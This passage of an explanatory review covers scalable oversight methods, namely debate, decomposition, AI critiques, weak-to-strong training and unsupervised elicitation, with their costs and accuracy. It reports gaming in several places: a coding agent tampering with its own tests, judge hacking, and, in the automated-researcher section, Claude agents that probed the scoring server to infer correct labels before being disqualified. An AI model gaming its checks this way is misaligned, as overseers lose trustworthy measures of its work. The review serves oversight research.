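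Results on mathematics may also understate what debate can do. Finding a faulty step was not enough to show that an answer was wrong, because a flawed solution can still reach the right number. On a research report or a code review, pointing out one serious flaw may be all the judge needs.

The argument for safety also has an untested step. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will catch supervision mistakes, such as rewarding a coding agent for tampering with its own tests, before they teach a model that the ends justify the means. Their experiment measured accuracy and judge hacking, but did not check whether debate-trained models behave better in other respects.

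For tasks without clear answers, the team suggests training with small models and using a more powerful judge that was not involved in training in place of ground truth. This would be convenient but risky, because Zhou's larger judges and those used by Liu and colleagues also took no part in training, yet they approved of tricks that smaller models had learned. If debate and the baseline both produced convincing nonsense, a stronger AI judge might not detect it.

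Human experts would have to check at least a sample of the outputs. Detecting a five-point difference between two trained models takes about 1,300 outputs from each. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that grading a piece of professional work costs $86, so the test would cost about $224,000. In practice it would cost more, because their experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

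## Critiques and decomposition

The first critique accounts for most of the accuracy an AI judge gains from debate, and the formal protocols work by splitting an argument into parts small enough to judge. A developer can use either critique or decomposition without running a debate. Researchers have tested both outside debate, in some cases with human judges.

### From parts to a label

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a form of decomposition called iterated amplification. It is meant for questions too big for one person to judge, such as which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. One round of training goes like this:

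1. A person splits the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost to build and which passengers it would serve badly.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person weighs the answers and picks a design. That choice is the label.
4. The model trains to make the same choice directly, without the smaller questions.

In the next round, the copies are slightly better, so they can help the person make better decisions. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so the person only has to handle some of the questions. After training, the developer keeps the main model and discards the rest of the setup.

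Christiano and colleagues point out that the copies of the model do not have to work together efficiently. If ten copies do 10% better than one, the model can still learn from their answers. But this could be very poor value, since the developer pays for ten answers and a person's time to get a slightly better label.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose a piece of work has ten parts that must all be right, and a judge's verdict on each part is correct 95% of the time. If the judge's errors are independent, all ten verdicts will be correct about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

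The usual rule is to reject the work if any part fails. With ten parts, the judge then rejects 40% of sound work, because one false alarm is enough, but accepts only 3% of work with a single flawed part. Youden's index is 0.57, the same as for a reviewer who judges the whole work correctly 78% of the time. So if reading the ten parts takes as long as reading the whole, splitting the work helps only where a single reviewer would be right less than 78% of the time.

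More judges can repair most of the damage:

| Rule for each part | Accuracy on one part | Chance that all ten verdicts are right | Verdicts needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask one judge | 95% | 60% | 10 |
| Ask until two judges agree | 99.3% | 93% | 21 |
| Ask until three judges agree | 99.9% | 99% | 32 |

By the break-even formula, waiting for two judges to agree makes the label worth 2.6 times as much for 2.1 times the price, so it is worthwhile. Waiting for three makes the label worth 3.0 times as much for 3.2 times the price, which is slightly too expensive.

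All of this depends on judges making mistakes independently. If a judge gets five verdicts in a hundred wrong, and any other judge would get two of those five wrong too, no amount of voting can get all ten verdicts right more than 82% of the time. Redundancy matters less for the stable arguments that newer debate protocols require, because their conclusions hold even when a few verdicts are wrong.

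### Algorithms, film reviews and novels

Christiano and colleagues tried their method on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model is given a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and must find where an item ends up after repeating that shuffle up to 63 times. To find the item's place after 32 shuffles, a program queries the model for its place after 16, then queries it again for where an item in that place ends up after 16 more.

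The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions. The computation per question roughly doubled. Accuracy fell slightly with each level because an answer at one level depends on several from the level below.

These conditions were very favourable. A program did all the splitting, and the basic facts it looked up were always correct, so the lowest-level answers introduced no errors. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments do not show whether people can split up real tasks.

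The research organisation Ought (2020) studied part of that question with human judges. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw only one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

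Accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations and 69% when they saw subclaims too. Ought chose the best scoring rule for each condition afterwards, which inflates all three figures. The final four-point gain amounts to two of the 49 claims, and adding subclaims also raised the number of judgements per claim from seven to about 32. With subclaims, judges wrongly rejected 14 of the 24 true claims and wrongly accepted only one of the 25 false ones. They disagreed so much that another scoring rule brought accuracy back down to 55%.

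Some failures came from faulty inferences between steps. One false claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. He actually wanted people to see the film's artistic take on history. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and Ebert's excitement that it was spreading, so together they seemed to support the claim well. The judges missed the error, which no single quotation could have revealed.

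An Ebert review is about 5,000 characters long and takes three or four minutes to read. Making thirty-two judgements surely took longer, so for texts this short, having one careful reader read the whole review is a better use of time.

Books are a better case for decomposition. Wu and colleagues' labellers needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, but only 10 to 15 minutes for a labelling task on one part. This accounts for the fifty-fold saving in time per training label. Judging a summary of a whole book takes much longer, because someone has to check every part. A 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens. If passages average 1,000 tokens, comparing two summaries of each one, at the 1.8 minutes that Wu and colleagues measured, takes about four hours. Checking the higher levels adds to this, so the whole check takes at least a third as long as reading the book.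 The equal-time baseline is a person who skims the book for four hours, which the experiment did not include.

The summaries were only occasionally good. Labellers who had read the books gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a six out of seven and over 15% a five, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book scores were also lower than those for any individual step. Labellers compared each summary only with the text directly beneath it, so they could not catch mistakes from further down. In one case, the model saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks a character to dance, and it summarised the request as a marriage proposal. A labeller who compared the next summary up with this one would have found nothing wrong.

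Labels from the upper levels added little. A model trained only on the opening of each book, up to the first combined summary, did about as well as one trained on whole books. Wu and colleagues suspect that the labels were worse at these levels, since labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

### What long context windows changed

The models in that experiment could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they had to read books in pieces. Models in 2026 can read a whole novel at once. At GPT-5.2 Pro's input price, an AI judge could read one for about $2.80. Paying a person $50 an hour to read the same book costs $600, and checking the passages costs about $200.

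Long context windows have therefore removed the model's need to split a book, and they have made model judges a very cheap alternative to human labels. A human judge still needs 12 hours to read the book. A model judge that sees the whole chapter should at least be able to tell a dance from a proposal. A developer would have to use books that people have read to measure whether it also notices small details that build up a theme over 300 pages.

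Decomposition is still useful when the work is too long for any model to read at once, or when people need to audit it. Wu and colleagues note that a person can trace a single fact in a summary back to the original text. Decomposition may also help with work that is hard to judge for other reasons, though the evidence is thin. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, a November note by Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), tested ways of checking research. Debate added little or nothing to a lone AI judge, and a decomposition did better, but by a margin within noise.

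### Showing a critique to a person

A model can help in a much simpler way by pointing out possible flaws and leaving the verdict to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked labellers to list everything wrong with short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time, although most of the extra flaws were minor.

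A harder test used summaries in which the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. Labellers found the flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. Two unaided labellers would find it 47% of the time if their errors were independent (1 − 0.73²), so the critiques helped almost as much as a second labeller would. At the roughly one cent per call that Arcadia Alignment's team paid for Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight critiques would cost less than ten cents.

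The writers of the flawed summaries considered 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers'. Because the assisted labellers made more criticisms, they also made more invalid ones, about 0.4 per summary rather than 0.2.

Critiques looked less useful when no person was involved. When Saunders and colleagues had the model revise its own summaries, revising in response to a well-chosen critique beat revising without one. But with roughly equal compute, writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best appeared to work at least as well.

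McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and CriticGPT learned from the ratings.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review, worth $50 at the median rate for evaluating code. On errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, even though a person had already caught these errors once. But CriticGPT also invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did.

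Contractors who started from CriticGPT's review mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own. These human-AI teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than people working without it. The $50 of human time therefore went mostly toward removing false alarms.

These results are hard to turn into a figure for label accuracy, because every program in the main tests contained a known bug. The tests therefore could not measure how often a reviewer with CriticGPT would reject good code.

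In a further experiment, McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate test without critiques, second raters did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the difference is selection, because the critic had picked out the suspicious answers. For someone who pays per review, that selection is part of the benefit, since rechecks found apparent errors four times as often. Some of these errors may not have been real, because a rater who has just read a critique may be too ready to believe it.

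McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the better labels produce a better model, because training both ways would have been too expensive. They warn that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own, which a model can learn to exploit.

As of 2026, researchers who annotate long agent runs often start with a model's findings, as *Counsel* and *Failure as a Process* both did. The model's help probably has to be specific. GPT-4's lists of questions to look into did not help the freelancers in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, whereas a critique that names a faulty line gives the reviewer something to check.

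### Critiques of critiques

A judge who cannot tell whether a critique is right could ask for a critique of the critique, and repeat this until the remaining question is easy. In recursive self-critique, the same model writes the critiques at every level. The method depends on each level being easier to judge than the one before, just as confirming a reported bug is usually easier than finding it.

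The first extra level of checking seems to help much more than the next. Suppose 71 of 100 critiques are valid, as with the assisted labellers above, and a second-level check classifies 90% of critiques correctly. It would discard seven valid critiques and keep 64, along with three invalid ones, so 96% of the remaining critiques would be valid. Another check of the same quality would remove two or three more invalid critiques and another six valid ones.

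Saunders and colleagues used something like the first extra level, in which their model scored its own critiques for validity. Critiques appeared to improve the model's revisions only when it used these scores to choose the best critiques. The model could sometimes detect that an answer was flawed but not write a critique that named the flaw, and larger models showed no clear sign of closing this gap. Further levels cannot solve this problem, because they have nothing to examine if no critique mentions the flaw. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained had similar trouble conveying its knowledge to the judge.

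McAleese and colleagues describe critique as only the first step of a recursive scheme and say they do not know when another step becomes appropriate.

### Having a critic choose what to check

Critiques and decomposition can also work together. A critic picks the most suspicious part, and the judge checks only that one. In the ten-part example, the judge then accepts 95% of sound work, up from 60%, because it has one chance of raising a false alarm instead of ten.

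If one part is flawed and the critic picks it with probability c, the judge accepts the work with probability 0.05c + 0.95(1 − c), or 0.95 − 0.9c. Subtracting this from 0.95, the probability that the judge accepts sound work, gives a Youden's index of 0.9c. A critic that finds the flawed part more than 63% of the time produces a better label than ten separate verdicts do, with a tenth of the judging. A critic that picks at random has a c of 0.1 and is nearly useless.

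*RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic) used this method for training in its biography experiment, where a program looked up only the fact that the critic doubted. In the programming version, the critic proposed a test that the code might fail. This raised the average score across several benchmarks by less than a point over ordinary training on test results, but it used 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000, and 192,000 test runs instead of 7.9 million. The saving matters more for biographies, because a lookup takes many more resources than a test run. Neither count includes the resources used to train and run the critic.

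The same experiments give evidence on whether the critic needs to be trained, which the debate experiments left open. A 4-billion-parameter model writing biographies got 82.5% of its facts right with a fixed critic and 81.7% with a trained one. It reached the higher figure by writing less, with about 18 correct facts per biography instead of 22. On code, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42% to 34% as the programmer model learned to avoid them, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished model was small. It solved 93.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems out of 164.

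All of this depends on a trustworthy check. When the *RLAC* team replaced the lookup results with random ones, the trained writer got 60.7% of its facts right, slightly less than before training. The calculation above also assumes that the judge stays 95% accurate regardless of the critic's claims. A lookup's accuracy doesn't depend on those claims, but the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested were much less accurate when the critic was wrong.

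### One reviewer with the same budget

Adding a critique to a $50 human code review costs a few cents, which even a barely measurable gain in accuracy would justify. The time reviewers spend on false alarms costs more. If false alarms add ten minutes to a 50-minute review, the label costs 20% more, and Youden's index has to rise by about a tenth to compensate, for instance from 0.50 to 0.55. A critic that raises the detection of hidden flaws from 27% to 45% should easily achieve that, unless reviewers also start rejecting a lot of good work. On short items with clear criteria, people miss little, so critiques may not improve accuracy enough to justify the added cost.

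Critiques are much harder to justify on cost when the judge is an AI model. A critic that costs as much as the judge doubles the price of a label, so the index has to rise by 41% to make up for it. If the critic is a stronger model at five times the judge's price, the index has to rise by 145%, which is impossible if the unaided judge's index is already above 0.41. The developer would do better to spend the money on a stronger judge or more labels, unless the answers cost so much to produce that the price of judging them hardly matters.

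Having people judge every part is the hardest option to justify. With ten parts and one verdict each, it is less accurate than any reviewer who can read the whole work in the same time and be right more than 78% of the time. It is most likely to do better on work that takes many hours to read, splits cleanly into parts and can tolerate a few wrong verdicts. Even for such work, a developer should first try a model that reads everything and flags passages for one person to check.

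## Weak-to-strong training against cheaper ways to use the same labels

Debate, critiques and decomposition cost money because they are meant to improve the labels. Weak-to-strong training keeps the weak model's labels and relies on the strong model to outperform the weak one. It is among the cheapest forms of supervision, since a small model can label thousands of examples for a few dollars. But a developer has other cheap options, such as buying a few hundred expert labels, labeling only easy examples, or having the strong model label everything itself.

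### What the performance gap recovered measures

The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the student's lead over its weak teacher, divided by the lead it would have after training on correct labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) turned the science questions in SciQ into true-or-false judgements. Their 1.8-billion-parameter teacher scored 83.8%, and a 14-billion-parameter student scored 93.4% after training on correct labels. If that student had scored 90.0% after training on the teacher's labels instead, its PGR would have been (90.0 − 83.8) / (93.4 − 83.8) = 6.2 / 9.6, or 65%.

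That percentage is a poor measure of how good the student is. When Lang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-2 as the teacher, which scored 64.7%, their best student also recovered 65% of the gap but scored only 83.3%, nearly seven points below the student in the example.

PGR also gives the weak labels credit for what the strong model already knew. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, paired a 1-billion-parameter teacher with a 13-billion-parameter student on five multiple-choice tests. The PGR column below follows from their average accuracies:

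| | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 43.1% | 0% |
| Student without any training on the task | 73.8% | 81% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 74.7% | 83% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% | 100% |

The weak labels added less than one point, yet the PGR is 83%. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by measuring from the untrained strong model, which would put the recovery at 12%. The choice of floor matters as much here as it did for the 45% from debate training.

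Even a high PGR can leave the student less accurate than one trained on a few correct labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found that GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a yes-or-no version of the MMLU exam questions after training on about ten correct examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts. Their weak labels for MMLU were 70.2% accurate. If 92% is close to the ceiling, a student with a PGR of 80% would score about 88%, four points below the model trained on ten correct labels.

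### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. They tested them on 22 language tasks with two possible answers, chess puzzles, and predicting which ChatGPT answers people preferred. Students beat their teachers in almost every case, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, the strongest student recovered about 25% of the gap with the weakest teacher and often more than 50% with stronger teachers. On chess, recovery was close to zero with the smallest teachers. On human preferences, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

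The best-known improvement is the confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own predictions. In a common version, the student's current prediction is rounded to 0 (false) or 1 (true), then averaged with the teacher's label to give the training target. Suppose the teacher gives a claim a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it more than 50%. The target is then (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65, so the student is trained to treat the claim as probably true even though the teacher labelled it probably false. When the gap between teacher and student was widest, the confidence loss raised median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

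The method did less well in later tests. Mallen and Belrose found that it made almost no difference. Lang and colleagues found that with GPT-2 as teacher, it raised the student's accuracy on SciQ from 77.9% to 82.2%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered the student's accuracy from 65.9% to 62.2%, below the teacher's 64.9%.

The poor result on human preferences matters most for cost, because the reward in RLHF comes from a model that predicts preferences. Burns and colleagues raised recovery by 10 to 20 points by first training the student on the text of the answers, with the preferences hidden. They did not test whether the resulting reward model is vulnerable to judge hacking, because they did not train an assistant against it.

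They also found that students often improved at first and then began to copy the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked raised recovery by 15 points compared with training to the end. Finding that peak requires correct labels, so a developer who buys a few hundred may get good value from using them only to decide when to stop.

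### A few correct labels or many weak ones

Mallen and Belrose asked how to divide a fixed budget. They priced a correct label at one unit and a weak label at a tenth of that. The weak labels came from a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and the student, Llama 3 8B, trained on the weak labels first and the correct ones second. The table gives the best result for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions about common sense and reading:

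| Budget, in correct labels | Student's accuracy | Share of weak labels in the best mix |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60% | 100% |
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

As a developer's budget grows, the best purchase changes from only weak labels, to a mixture, to only correct labels. At a budget equal to the cost of 257 correct labels, a mixture with 90% weak labels has about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so roughly half of the money goes to correct labels. At a budget of 1,025, weak labels take up only about 4% of the spending. That budget is about $21,500 if a correct label costs the $21 estimated earlier for an expert science question.

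Under the break-even formula, which assumes random errors, weak labels would be the better choice at every budget as long as they were a tenth of the price and more than about 66% accurate. In practice, adding more weak labels stops helping at some point, probably because a weak teacher keeps making the same kinds of mistakes and the student eventually learns them.

The price of a weak label also excludes the cost of training the teacher. Mallen and Belrose trained it on 8,000 correct labels, about twice as many as the student needed to reach 87% by itself. This setup is reasonable in a simulation, where the teacher stands for a person whose training somebody else has paid for, but it makes less sense as a practical training method, because a developer with 8,000 correct labels can train the strong model on them directly.

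Two refinements need few extra resources. Adding two worked examples to the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to five points, and it hardly mattered whether their labels were correct. Sending experts the examples the student was least certain about after training on weak labels gained two points at the 257 budget, though that is within the margin of error. The experts would have to wait for that training to finish.

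Stronger students need fewer correct labels. On MMLU, 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's full ability, but 256 were enough to bring out most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o mini needed about ten, although its earlier training as an assistant may have helped. If the trend holds for 2026 models, weak labels are worth buying only when a developer cannot afford even a few dozen correct ones, or when nobody can produce them.

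### Correct labels on easy tasks

Experts who cannot label hard cases reliably may still be able to label easy ones. Hase and colleagues trained models on only easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In one test, they gave Llama 2 70B ten high-school science questions with answers, then tested it on college-level ones. Other tests used mathematics problems and trivia, with difficulty measured by school grade, expert rating or the number of reasoning steps. They compared the results with those of a model given the same number of hard questions with correct answers.

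Hase and colleagues found that training on easy labels usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard labels gave. They measured improvement from the untrained strong model, so a given percentage is harder to reach than the same PGR. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, buying easy ones gave better results on hard questions more often than not. Easy labels also gave better results on the college questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. A 20% error rate is realistic, since experts in the field get more than a quarter of the hardest graduate-level science questions wrong.

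Recovery on college science fell as the training questions got easier, from 74% with eighth-grade questions to 57% with third-grade ones. Both the easy and the hard training sets had at most a few hundred examples, so the experiment does not show how easy labels would compare with thousands of hard ones. College questions are also hard only in a limited sense, because somebody already knows the answers and the models may have seen them in pretraining. A model trained on labeled bugs in fifty-line programs would have to generalize further to judge a million lines of code.

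Even so, training on easy examples is a serious alternative to weak-to-strong training. It uses labels that people can get right, and a developer can test it by training on the easiest third of the examples and measuring accuracy on somewhat harder ones that experts can still check.

### Elicitation without outside labels

If the strong model already knows the answers, it may not need a teacher. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization. It looks for a set of labels that fit together, in two senses. The model should be able to predict each label from all the others, and the labels should not contradict each other. For instance, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct. The search goes as follows:

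1. The program gives random labels to about eight examples.
2. It picks another example and asks the model for the most likely label, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program changes whichever of the two makes the whole set fit together best.
4. It keeps the change if the overall score rises. Early in the search, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape from a bad start.

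The strong model then trains on the finished labels. On school mathematics and common misconceptions, this matched training on correct labels. On judging which of two chat answers was more helpful and harmless, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues also tested a task at which models are much better than people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time, and the model was right 80% of the time, the same as when it trained on correct labels.

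They then used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from Claude Opus 4's reward model, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy. The direct saving was also small, because 5,000 ordinary human labels would cost at most $3,500 at the Skywork team's estimate of 10 to 70 cents for comparing two chat answers. The method is therefore more attractive when human labels are unreliable than when they are just expensive.

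The method cannot teach a model a preference that the model couldn't predict from its earlier training. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing, although a few labels would have been enough to convey the rule.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why the method works. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, most of which generalise badly. Preferring the behaviour that is most likely as a whole under the pretrained model rules out many of the bad ones.

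What the model finds most natural may not be the truth, however. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built tests with three complications that ordinary benchmarks lack:

- **A more obvious pattern.** When the task was to say whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead.
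- **Lopsided data.** Almost all the computer commands in one training set were safe, as they would be in practice, and the model had to learn to recognise malicious ones.
- **Questions without an answer.** One set mixed mathematics with political opinions, on which a good method should report low confidence.

No method did reliably well on any of the three, and combining several methods helped only partly. The tests included a variant of Internal Coherence Maximization that needs much less compute, in which the model labels examples, rereads them with its own labels attached and labels them again. They also included an extreme form of easy-to-hard training, in which the easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger. Because these examples were so different from the target task, the poor results are not strong evidence against training on easy versions of the same task.

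Developers should therefore keep some correct labels for checking. With a few hundred, they could detect that a model had sorted statements by party. A search for coherence could never detect this, because labels by party are perfectly coherent.

### When more weak labels do not help

Human labellers often have to judge material unlike anything they learned from, such as scans from an unfamiliar machine. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this with image classifiers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. The teacher learned from clean photographs and then labelled distorted ones for the student. The student performed worse than its teacher for 11 of the 19 kinds of distortion.

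Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first trains on images that all the teachers label the same way, and then learns how much weight to give each teacher on the rest. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, even without correct labels to guide it, and RAVEN improved on the best alternative by 33% to 57%, depending on the type of task. This only works if the teachers differ, because if unfamiliar material misleads them all in the same way, the student starts by training on their shared errors.

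*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common approaches have errors that no amount of data can remove. The proof treats a pretrained model as a mix of several hidden ways of answering, and further training aims to change the proportions. For example, suppose the model can answer medical questions either like a doctor or like a forum poster. The developer wants it to answer like a doctor, and the weak labels come from a doctor who makes mistakes.

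Training the student directly on these labels teaches it their mistakes. Label refinement instead shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples and asks it to write better labels. But a careless doctor's answers could also have come from a well-informed poster, so the strong model still sometimes answers like a poster. Both methods are statistically inconsistent, meaning their error does not shrink to zero as the number of examples grows. Somerstep and colleagues describe a consistent procedure but consider it impractical for real language tasks.

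The proof does not establish how large the leftover error is, and a developer may accept a small one. Still, the proof fits the budget experiment, where weak labels eventually stopped being useful while correct labels remained useful.

Training for longer can make the student less accurate. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small neural networks that learn from simple artificial images. With plenty of data, the student came close to zero error early in training, while it still disagreed with many of the weak labels. By the time it fitted every label, its error had risen almost to the teacher's. Burns and colleagues saw the same decline in language models, which is a reason to keep some correct labels for deciding when to stop.

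### Choosing which weak labels to trust

If some weak labels do harm, a developer can try to leave them out. Lang and colleagues trained the strong model to predict whether it knew the answer to a question. When it was at least 80% sure, it trained on its own answer. Otherwise it used the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With the 1.8-billion-parameter teacher, this gained about 2.5 points over plain weak-to-strong training on each of three tests:

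| Accuracy in percent | Teacher | Plain weak-to-strong | Selective | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

To learn when it knows an answer, the model needs another set of questions with known correct answers. These questions can be about a different subject.

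Uzunoğlu and colleagues came closer to matching correct labels by filtering the teacher's labels. They trained a small network, the trust function, to predict from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was right, and kept only the labels with the highest scores. On the multiple-choice tests, about 98% of the labels they kept were correct. The 13-billion-parameter student in the earlier table scored 74.7% with unfiltered labels, 80.9% with filtered labels and 81.2% with correct labels. Across eight teacher-student pairs, training on filtered labels was statistically indistinguishable from training on correct labels in five, better in one and worse in two.

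Filtering made less difference in competition mathematics. An 8-billion-parameter student solved 18.9% of the problems before training, 26.0% after training on unfiltered labels, 26.6% with filtered labels and 27.4% with correct ones. Unfiltered labels thus produced a gain of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for correct labels, even though the teacher solved only about 4% of the test problems.

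The trust function also has to be trained on correct labels, which for the multiple-choice tests were the answers to MMLU. It transferred well to other multiple-choice questions but poorly to different kinds of task, such as chess. A developer with many correct answers to similar questions could also train the strong model on them directly, as Hase and colleagues did. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not include this among their main baselines, so it is unclear how much the weak teacher contributes once those answers are available.

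The weak model can also give feedback instead of labels. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a weak model comment on the strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. On an instruction-following test, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On competition mathematics, a critic that solved 40% of the problems helped a stronger model improve from 72% to 75%, or two more problems out of 60.

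It is doubtful how much of this gain came from the comments. On the instruction test, the strong model got at least one of 16 attempts right on 78% of questions when working alone and on 91% with the weak critic. The figure was still 88% when Jin and colleagues reused a comment that had ruined a correct answer, wherever they could find one. Most of the gain may come from having a second try, and a fair baseline would let the strong model revise without any comment. The researchers' training method also keeps only comments that lead to a correct answer, so it needs a way to check answers, and a developer who has one can use ground-truth training instead.

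### Claude agents that search for better methods

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Anthropic, 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on the problem. The agents were given a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, a 4-billion-parameter student and a set of chat answers with human preferences. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. After each attempt, a server returned the PGR.

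Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. The human baseline was modest, since the two people adjusted known methods and had much less working time, but the difference is still very large.

Many of the successful methods were simple ways of choosing which weak labels to trust. One kept the half of the examples whose labels best matched those of similar examples, and reached 0.75. Another trained first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on the rest, and reached 0.68.

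The score of 0.97 probably overstates the agents' performance, because they could submit unlimited attempts to the test that produced it. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one prediction at a time and inferred the correct label from whether the score rose. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers say they detected and disqualified such entries, but they had not predicted these tricks.

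New tasks are therefore a better test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method. The code result is still about twice the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. The team tried only one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. The team suspects that its way of reading the model's opinions was too crude.

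The search also needed correct labels, because the server used them to compute every score. A developer cannot run it on a task that nobody can grade, and can only hope that a method found on another task will transfer. On a task that people can grade, $18,000 would buy more than 25,000 comparisons of chat answers at the highest Skywork estimate, or about 850 expert science labels at $21 each. The search is good value only if its methods work on many tasks, and the result with Sonnet 4 does not yet support that.

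### Whether weak models make human mistakes

In most of these experiments, a small AI model stands in for a person. The main objection, which Burns and colleagues raised themselves, is that this could make weak-to-strong training look better in the laboratory than it would with human labels. A very capable model that has read a vast amount of human writing will be good at predicting what people believe, including what they get wrong, so the easiest way for it to fit human labels may be to imitate human judgement. The errors of a small language model are probably harder to imitate, because the strong model has had little practice at predicting them.

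They found that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded copying. That is encouraging if the teacher is a small model. But if it happens because small models' mistakes are hard to predict, larger students may copy human mistakes more often, since they should be better at predicting people.

Their reply is only partial. They simulated teachers with different kinds of errors and found that students did generalise less well when the errors were easy to imitate, but the confidence loss could still help. They also suggested checking the analogy with real people, for example by having third-graders supervise a strong model.

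Wen, Ankner and colleagues provide some evidence from real human labels, and it is not encouraging. On the chat comparisons, models trained on crowdworkers' labels did worse than models trained on their own labels. On the blog posts, training on human labels did not bring out an ability that the model clearly had, but those labels were only 54% accurate, so they contained little information for any method to use. In a separate test, the model's own labels worked better than labels with the same overall accuracy but random errors. The kind of error therefore matters as well as the number, so a result with one kind of teacher is weak evidence about another.

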